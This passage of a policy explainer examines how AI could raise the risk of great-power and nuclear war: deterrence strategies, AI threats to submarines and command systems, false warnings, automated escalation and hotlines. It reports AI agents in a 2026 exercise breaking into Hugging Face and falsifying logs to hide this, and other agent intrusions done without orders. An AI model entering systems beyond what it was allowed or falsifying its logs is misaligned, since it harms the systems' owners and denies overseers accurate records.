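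China has less to lose from a war that stops chip production in Taiwan if the United States has already cut off its access to advanced chips. Such a war would then hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, so an invasion or blockade could work as a preventive attack on American AI without any strike on the United States itself. China might hope for this effect even if it couldn't capture the factories intact.

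We can't estimate the size of the effect from a simulation, particularly one in which a moderator sets the odds. Before attacking Taiwan, China would also have to weigh the economic damage and the danger of fighting the United States. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so only the increase in the chance of war counts as AI's contribution. A war over Taiwan could still be one of the main ways AI leads to great-power conflict, because the dispute already exists and governments have plans for fighting over it.

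### Restraint and riding it out

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr evaluated MAIM, and two of them have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader, and its rivals would gain less by attacking it.

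Rideout doesn't require the United States to trust China. Patell and Guest take on the harder problem of how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence, even if it could. Any penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh the gains, which could be enormous for a government that wanted to dominate. Leaders also change, so a sincere promise from one president might not bind the next.

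In Patell and Guest's model, a government can't prove its good intentions just by spending money, because an aggressive government would spend it too. The aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war until its AI is ready. A public promise is somewhat better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant state might not care. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the United States putting valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word, though the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination.

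Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. No one yet knows how to make such refusals fully reliable. A rival would need proof that every American system it knew of would refuse, and that there were no secret ones. Even then, an AI limited to ordinary research might invent something that the military could use without the AI's help.

These problems are most serious if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Real governments would be less sure. In the earlier example, the rival's loss is 100 if it loses its independence and 30 if it goes to war. If an attack would certainly work and no other war is likely, the rival attacks when it sees more than a 30% chance of losing its independence. It therefore attacks if it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and thinks there is a 40% chance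 that the United States would abuse it. But if the rival sees only a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that the United States would gain it if so, the chance of losing its independence falls to about 20%. The rival then holds back, even though it trusts American intentions no more than before.

This makes war look more avoidable than it would if peace required complete trust, because modest reassurance could be enough when a rival is close to the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. Patell and Guest quote them as claiming that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that they don't consider whether a state could build that trust deliberately.

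Restraint and Rideout would reduce the danger of war without necessarily slowing AI down. Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. If Rideout worked, the risk of an AI takeover might stay about the same while the risk of war fell, and war's share of the total risk would shrink. MAIM could reduce both risks if governments took the threats seriously and slowed down, but it could cause the war it was supposed to prevent if they misjudged each other.

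## Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike?

A government has less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence if its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack. James Fearon makes this point with North Korea in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), his chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, even if AI made one great power enormously richer than another, the richer country still could not safely conquer the weaker one. That would change if AI could neutralise the weaker country's nuclear weapons.

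In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the other side's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the communications a government needs to order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles the other side still launched.

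### Submarines, launchers and silos

Nuclear states protect their weapons mainly by hiding them or shielding them with concrete. Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and Winter-Levy says modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help searchers by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine that was found.

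In the newest technical assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only one application, using AI to process sonar signals, would improve detection. He expects gradual progress and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a country can also use new sensors and drones to protect its own submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which may also help submarines hide.

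Others are less confident. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of evading future detection "may be insuperable". Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could take the lead in fielding new undersea technology, partly because it is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. But he was most concerned about narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, which are much easier to monitor than the open ocean.

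Mobile launchers look more exposed. Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks, which move from place to place and hide in tunnels and under netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at finding patterns in large datasets. An attacker wouldn't need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. In open country, that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so seeing a launcher ten times as often would shrink it a hundredfold. A simple countermeasure is to drive faster, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area where it could be.

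Missile silos don't move and their locations are known, so their safety depends on how well they withstand a near miss. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate missiles were making hardened silos vulnerable and better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) They concluded that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent" and that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals. Replying to a related article, MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald wrote that many technologies are improving, but that this doesn't establish a dramatically new era. They wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that arms racing was nearly inevitable.

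Even a vulnerable silo makes an attack harder, because its missiles can take off before the attacker's warheads land. Many nuclear states plan for this under a policy called launch on warning. To prevent such a launch, an attacker would have to strike very quickly or disable the warning system first.

### Ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99%, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10%. To reduce that to 1%, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance against each.

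A small fleet is more vulnerable. Britain has all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only one submarine on patrol. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying it would leave Britain a 10% chance of retaliating from the sea.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of finding one submarine doesn't depend on whether the others are found, which is probably wrong. Submarines of the same design make similar noises, and an attacker would search for them with similar sensors and software, so a method that finds one may well find the rest. In the extreme case, the method has a 90% chance of finding the whole fleet and a 10% chance of finding none of it.

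| How the attack works | Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors, if any survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Independent | 99% | 10% | 1 |
| All or nothing | 90% | 10% | 10 |

Shared weaknesses make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure worse for the attacker, since all ten submarines can then retaliate. A link between losses could also help the defender, because if the attacker hits one submarine a few minutes early, the others may have time to launch.

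An attacker also can't be sure of its own odds, because it can't rehearse against the real fleet and decoys may have fooled its software. Suppose planners promise a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, but the president thinks there is a 10% chance that they have misjudged the technology and the true figure is 50%. The chance that at least one submarine survives then rises from about 10% to 19%.

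To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy mobile launchers and silos as well as submarines. If it had a 90% chance of destroying all of each type in time, and these chances were independent, it would have a 73% chance of destroying everything, leaving a 27% chance of nuclear retaliation.

Even a much smaller chance of retaliation could deter an attack. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one surviving submarine would kill 20 million people (again, a made-up number), a 10% chance that it survives means 2 million expected deaths for the attacker, which hardly any foreign policy goal would justify.

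Strategists disagree about how useful it would be to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear arsenal but not all of it. The answer depends on how much damage a country considers unacceptable, which is a political question rather than a technical one. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make nuclear threats more credible well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

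### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences wouldn't have to destroy every missile before launch, because it could shoot down a few survivors in flight. But small chances of failure add up across many missiles, as they do when hunting many submarines. If 20 missiles survive and the defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through.

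Missile defence is physically very hard. A defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable training data on enemy decoys, and enemies could corrupt that data by staging misleading missile tests.

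In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so each dollar one side spends on missiles forces the other to spend ten on defense. If AI automated the engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage.

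That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. If each missile also carried nine convincing decoys that cost next to nothing, and the defence had to hit all ten objects, stopping one missile would again cost $10 million.

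Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development and another 21% to 22% to administration and sales. If AI eliminated both categories, between 31% and 51% of the costs would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because components such as satellite sensors cost far more than the materials in them.

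Pimpale also relies on satellites to find submarines, but these are among the technologies that Sanchez found would not improve detection. Sanchez assessed technologies that people can already study, while Pimpale imagines a country with a large AI lead building on a scale nobody could afford today. Even so, cheaper satellites would help only if they could detect submarines.

### Attacks on command systems

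The attacker could instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some nuclear powers have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI can do little to help an attacker against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess.

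AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and suggests that the same ability could help an attacker delay or confuse an enemy's warning system. He thinks an outright takeover is unlikely. Success against ordinary software is weak evidence that AI could break into nuclear networks, which are secret, partly cut off from other networks and probably among the best protected anywhere. An attacker would have to practise on a replica of the network, and the replica's accuracy would depend on what the attacker's spies had learned. The attacker would also have to stay inside the real network undetected. If the other side noticed the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack had begun.

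Fearon adds that disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some countries have also planned for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

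AI hacking could even discourage war. If both sides have AI hacking tools, neither can be confident that its own systems will work when it attacks, and Fearon thinks this would make starting a complex military operation riskier. The effect would disappear if one side could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks.

### Would the defender have time to respond?

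Fearon's main argument is that a threatened country would take countermeasures. It could add decoys, isolate its command networks more thoroughly and move its weapons at random, since no AI can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. If missile defence became perfect, a country could deliver nuclear weapons some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defence would not stop.

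The researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking, by making military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be impossible for any computer. Fearon largely agrees, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

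Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of a country's weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He objects to debates in which the AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against such an AI. He expects AI to endanger national security mainly by giving terrorists and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, great-power war makes up a smaller share of AI catastrophe risk than talk of decisive weapons suggests.

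Fearon's countermeasures take time, however, so a very fast AI takeoff could matter. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly share his view, but they warn of windows of vulnerability if one country's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt. In a mild precedent, the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States never got close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

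Rivals would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors or launched tens of thousands of interceptors, but they might see no change if it used better AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. That makes better analysis the more worrying route to a surprise attack. Still, armed forces usually take far longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and a president would have to risk the country's survival on a system that had never been used in a first strike.

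Pimpale thinks the attacker could also win a longer contest, because a rival without advanced AI might pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays to defeat it. This argument is less convincing for the simplest countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads or driving trucks faster, because they are cheap.

### A false belief could be enough

A country might act as if its nuclear forces were vulnerable even if they aren't. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's ability to locate submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. Merely suspecting that an adversary has this ability might have the same effect, and the adversary would struggle to disprove it because it can't show that its analysts have failed to find the other side's submarines without revealing how they look for them.

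The most obvious response to this vulnerability is to build more weapons. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking larger deployed arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents. Fear of AI would add to the pressure to expand, though not all of those gaps involve AI. Larger arsenals make a disarming strike harder, so they could make war less likely but deadlier if it happened.

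A frightened government might also put its forces on higher alert, rely more on launch on warning, or let lower-ranking officers decide to fire in case an attack cuts them off from the leadership. These steps make retaliation more certain, but also make accidents more likely and leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

The worst response would be to fire first. Suppose a government in a crisis fears an imminent nuclear attack. On a made-up scale of harm, firing first would bring retaliation that does it 80 units of harm. Waiting would do it no harm if no attack came. If one did come, the government would suffer 85 units if its own weapons survived, since it could still bargain over how the war ended, and 100 if they didn't. With secure weapons, it does better to fire first only if it is more than 94% sure that an attack is coming (80 divided by 85). With vulnerable weapons, the threshold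 falls to 80%. If AI also let it destroy enough enemy weapons to cut the harm from retaliation to 40 units, the threshold would fall to 40%.

A crisis is most dangerous when both sides' weapons are vulnerable, or when both governments think they are. Each then has a reason to fire first, and each knows that the other does too. Fearon thinks a nuclear war is more likely to start from this mutual fear than from a planned attack in peacetime, because he can think of few circumstances in which a disarming strike would seem worth the risk.

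A conventional war could produce the same fear. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that the United States is increasingly likely to attack an enemy's nuclear command systems during conventional fighting, even while trying to prevent escalation. Several nuclear states also seem to have adopted doctrines that demand more of those systems, so these states might escalate after less damage. If the United States launched cyberattacks on an enemy's radars and radio links only to help its own aircraft, the enemy might mistake the attacks for the start of a disarming strike.

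Governments can reduce these fears by making their weapons more secure, which would be worth doing even if AI never threatened them. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would be much easier for a country that was confident its weapons would survive a first strike. Treaties could cap interceptors, satellites or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large AI lead would agree to limits that mainly helped its rival. But if the rival panicked, it would probably attack that country, which gives the country a selfish reason not to threaten the rival's deterrent.

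## Could automated military systems escalate a crisis into nuclear war?

A government that plans to launch its missiles before enemy warheads can destroy them has only minutes to find out whether a warning is real. If it mistakes a false warning for a real one, it could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. AI could make such a mistake more likely without controlling any nuclear weapons. People may trust a false warning that AI produced, automated defences on the two sides may react to each other, or AI advice may lead a president to decide too quickly.

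RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). They added that this could change if armed forces put AI into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if AI gained unauthorized access to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that AI will not start a nuclear war in the near future, but that people might. Such safeguards protect well against a machine that tries to launch missiles itself, but less well against a president who orders a launch because of bad information.

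### False warnings

False alarms are much older than modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, broke protocol by refusing to report the warning as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

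A made-up example shows why such alarms are hard to judge. A warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, then

chance that an alarm is real = 0.99*p* / [0.99*p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*)]

On a quiet day, *p* might be 1 in a million. A million such days would include about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of a real attack. If a crisis raised *p* to 1 in 1,000, a million days would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. There would still be about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would then mean about a 91% chance of a real attack.

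| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| Mild crisis | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| Severe crisis, better software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 99% |

Leaders have to guess *p*. If they mistake a mild crisis for a severe one, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 9%. Anything that exaggerates a rival's hostility, including bad intelligence from AI, therefore makes false alarms more dangerous, even if the warning system is as accurate as before.

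AI could also make warning systems more accurate, which could make mistaken launches less likely for some governments but more likely for others. In the earlier example, a government that feared an imminent attack did better to fire first if it was more than 94% sure of the attack and its weapons were secure, or more than 80% sure if they were vulnerable. If the same thresholds apply to launching on a warning, then with the less accurate software, an alarm in a severe crisis leads the vulnerable government to launch and the secure one to wait. With the better software, the vulnerable government launches by mistake only a tenth as often, but the secure government now trusts the alarm enough to launch too, so it takes on a small risk of a mistaken launch.

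Petrov considered the small number of missiles, which the alarm did not factor in. If half of all false alarms showed five missiles or fewer, but only 1 in 100 real first strikes began with so few, this evidence would cut the chance of a real attack from 91% to about 17%, even in the severe crisis.

Programmers could easily write that rule into software once they had thought of it, but it is harder to prepare software for every way an alarm might fail to make sense. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions. Nobody has data from a real nuclear first strike against a nuclear power, so developers would have to train the software on simulations.

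We can't know whether Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, as Arab News says he did, because his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Petrov thought that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had passed the alarm on, and that the others were lucky he was on shift. A different officer might well have followed the protocol.

A false warning can also reach commanders as ordinary intelligence. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from a Chinese ship's manifest, along with secret signals intelligence and public information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which spread through the military. American forces were preparing to board the ship, with aircraft already in the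 air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

CNN first reported the incident in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes CNN's account to four people familiar with the episode and reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

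That seems a stretch, because China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. American intelligence made that mistake without AI, so we shouldn't assume that every AI error adds a new danger.

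AI may still make such errors more common and harder to catch. In the 2026 case, the second use of AI made the chatbot's guess look like normal intelligence. American officials told CNN they had no single standard for checking AI output, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. The Pentagon wants to give advanced AI tools to all three million of its military and civilian staff. If these tools lead to far more reports, even a low error rate could produce more false warnings than there are today.

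An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war between two others, could plant a false warning. Arab News describes investigations that found Israel had funded campaigns to influence chatbots' answers about Gaza, partly by publishing AI-generated papers through fake think tanks. The chatbot in the ship case also drew on public information, so someone could try to mislead a chatbot in the same way about a ship's cargo or a missile test.

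### Defences that react to each other

Automated defences could escalate a crisis before anyone has read a warning. BOL News describes this danger in its account of a dialogue between experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. For example, American software guarding a military network might detect suspicious activity from China and automatically disable the servers responsible. A Chinese program might then treat the damage as an attack and disable some American computers in return. Both programs would have worked as intended, but both countries would have suffered real damage by the time officials looked. If some of those computers carry warnings or orders for nuclear forces, leaders may have only minutes to work out whether the other side has started a war.

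People often compare automated escalation to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An automated program sold a huge number of futures contracts in a falling American stock market, and high-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. The Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes, leaving it down almost 1,000 points, or 9%, for the day. The recovery began after an exchange's computers paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and the Dow regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

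The flash crash shows how quickly programs can make each other's behaviour worse, but it ended well only because an exchange could stop everyone at once. Nobody has that power over the American and Chinese armed forces, and the destruction of a satellite can't be cancelled like a trade.

In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. A trading program can cause its worst damage without human help, but software that defends a network can't launch a missile. Somebody would have to decide that the damage justified a military response, and governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with much milder measures. Iran, for instance, did not go to war over Stuxnet.

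The danger is greater if the two countries are already fighting. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites linked to nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a suspected Pakistani nuclear site. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring, but the conflict lasted only a few days.

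AI systems outside the military have already entered other people's networks without orders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to Biddle, Anthropic has also disclosed that its software broke into other companies' networks during tests.

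None of these incidents caused a military crisis. The agents belonged to private companies, the victims had little reason to suspect an act of war, and Australia is an American ally. But the incidents show that an AI agent can enter a foreign government's system without being told to. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network during a standoff over Taiwan, the American government might truthfully say that nobody ordered the intrusion, and China might not believe it.

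### Advice that leaves less time to think

AI could also make war more likely even if people make every decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overload them with information during a crisis. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied psychic numbing, in which people feel little worse about a hundred thousand deaths than about a few. An AI summary that reduces expected deaths to a column of figures could make this worse.

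Kimball worries that AI could narrow the options leaders consider. Suppose an admiral asks an AI system how to respond to an attack on a ship, and it ranks four military options. The president, under pressure, picks the second. A person made the decision, but nobody considered calling the other government or waiting an hour, because neither was on the list. Kimball also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, which is especially risky because AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

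Reports from conventional wars suggest that AI speeds up targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Arab News reports that AI has helped Israeli analysts find up to 100 targets in a day, when they used to find about 50 in a year. An officer who had to approve 100 targets in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each. The officer would still make every decision, but might not have time to check whether the software was right.

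Whether AI gives leaders less time to deliberate depends more on how governments use the time it saves than on the software. If missiles will land in 20 minutes and staff need 12 to analyse the warning, the president has 8 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 2 minutes, the president has 18. But armed forces that fear a disarming strike might plan to respond within 6 minutes of the warning, because AI makes that possible, and the president would then have only 4.

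Lin also sees some benefits. His earlier article, *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight and suggests that it could help with planning and with predicting when equipment needs maintenance. A program that listed reasons why an alarm might be false could do part of Petrov's job. But outside simulated crises, there is very little evidence about how leaders would use AI advice when nuclear war seemed possible.

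### Automating retaliation on purpose

A government might also deliberately give up some control to convince an enemy that it would retaliate. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the country's leaders, automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official. The official still had to act, so the system was only partly automatic. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real.

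Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a state could use automation to keep other countries out while it attacks a neighbor. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear weapons if they intervene. NATO might not believe the threat, because it can retaliate, which would be disastrous for Russia. But if Russia has handed the decision to a machine, the threat becomes more credible, because it no longer depends much on whether Russian leaders would want to carry it out.

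They tested this idea by presenting the Estonian scenario to British members of parliament and the British public. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the academic paper on the research, reports that in its second study of the public, automated threats were again more credible than ordinary ones, but the difference in effectiveness was not statistically significant. The paper also found that making automated threats has drawbacks for the state that makes them. People who answer a survey aren't risking their own cities, so their answers may be a poor guide to what a cabinet would do.

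A state that automated retaliation would also risk its own destruction. If a warning system gave a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 and every alarm led to an automatic launch, the chance of a mistaken nuclear war would be about 1% over a 100-day crisis and about 31% over ten years. No sensible government would build a system that relied on a single alarm, and the Soviet Perimeter system didn't. Still, because the risk accumulates over time, a leader might be more tempted to turn such a system on for a few months than to leave it running permanently.

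### What nuclear states have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all critical actions involving nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A senior Trump administration official has since told Politico that the administration also supports human control, according to Futurism. Russia has made no comparable joint statement with the United States, but *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) found that all five nuclear-weapon states it studied, including Russia, agreed with keeping "humans-in-the-loop". The paper could not establish whether they meant the same thing by it.

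These promises are not binding treaties. Perry World House (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally renounced one. The Biden-Xi agreement leaves out the other nuclear powers, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. An inspector would also find it very hard to verify that software in a secret command system had no power to launch.

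A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions could leave most of the danger in place even if every state honoured it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, people in the loop used to do more than decide whether to launch. They also checked and analysed data from warning systems and dealt with technical problems. Petrov did this kind of work, and he had no authority to launch. If a state replaced officers like him with software but left the launch decision to a president, it could still truthfully say that a human made the decision.

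SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have not agreed on what terms such as "meaningful human control" mean. Some governments may not have settled on their own definitions. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command systems.

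AI develops quickly, so new rules might soon be out of date. Perry World House thinks people overstate this problem, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But the spread of chatbots through American intelligence agencies suggests that some kinds of AI can be adopted much faster. Any analyst can open a chatbot, whereas putting new software into a nuclear command system takes years of testing and approval.

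### Red lines and a hotline

The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue produced more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar limits and would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He asked the two countries to agree on a definition of meaningful human control and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. The experts would extend the protections to energy, finance and health care. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals.

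The proposed red lines restrict what governments order or allow. They would do less about an agent that escapes from a company's test, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody ordered or allowed. Companies would have to contain their agents better to prevent such accidents, and governments would need a way to explain any that still happened.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under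 development.

The two governments also have to agree on when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to call. He added that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn a rival about incidents it doesn't know about. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold would avoid constant calls about minor break-ins, but it might exclude quiet intrusions into military networks, which most need an explanation.

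A hotline also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if both sides answer, a government that had attacked on purpose would have a strong reason to call the attack an accident. Logs could help settle the question, but the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. A government could make its explanation more believable by shutting the agent down at once and helping the victim repair the damage, which a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do.

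## What happens when AI models play war games?

To study what advice AI would give in a nuclear crisis, researchers can put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries and record what they do. Armed forces have a practical interest in the results. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was evaluating language models in simulated conflicts, and a colonel said that the military could start using them "in the very near term".

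### The first experiments

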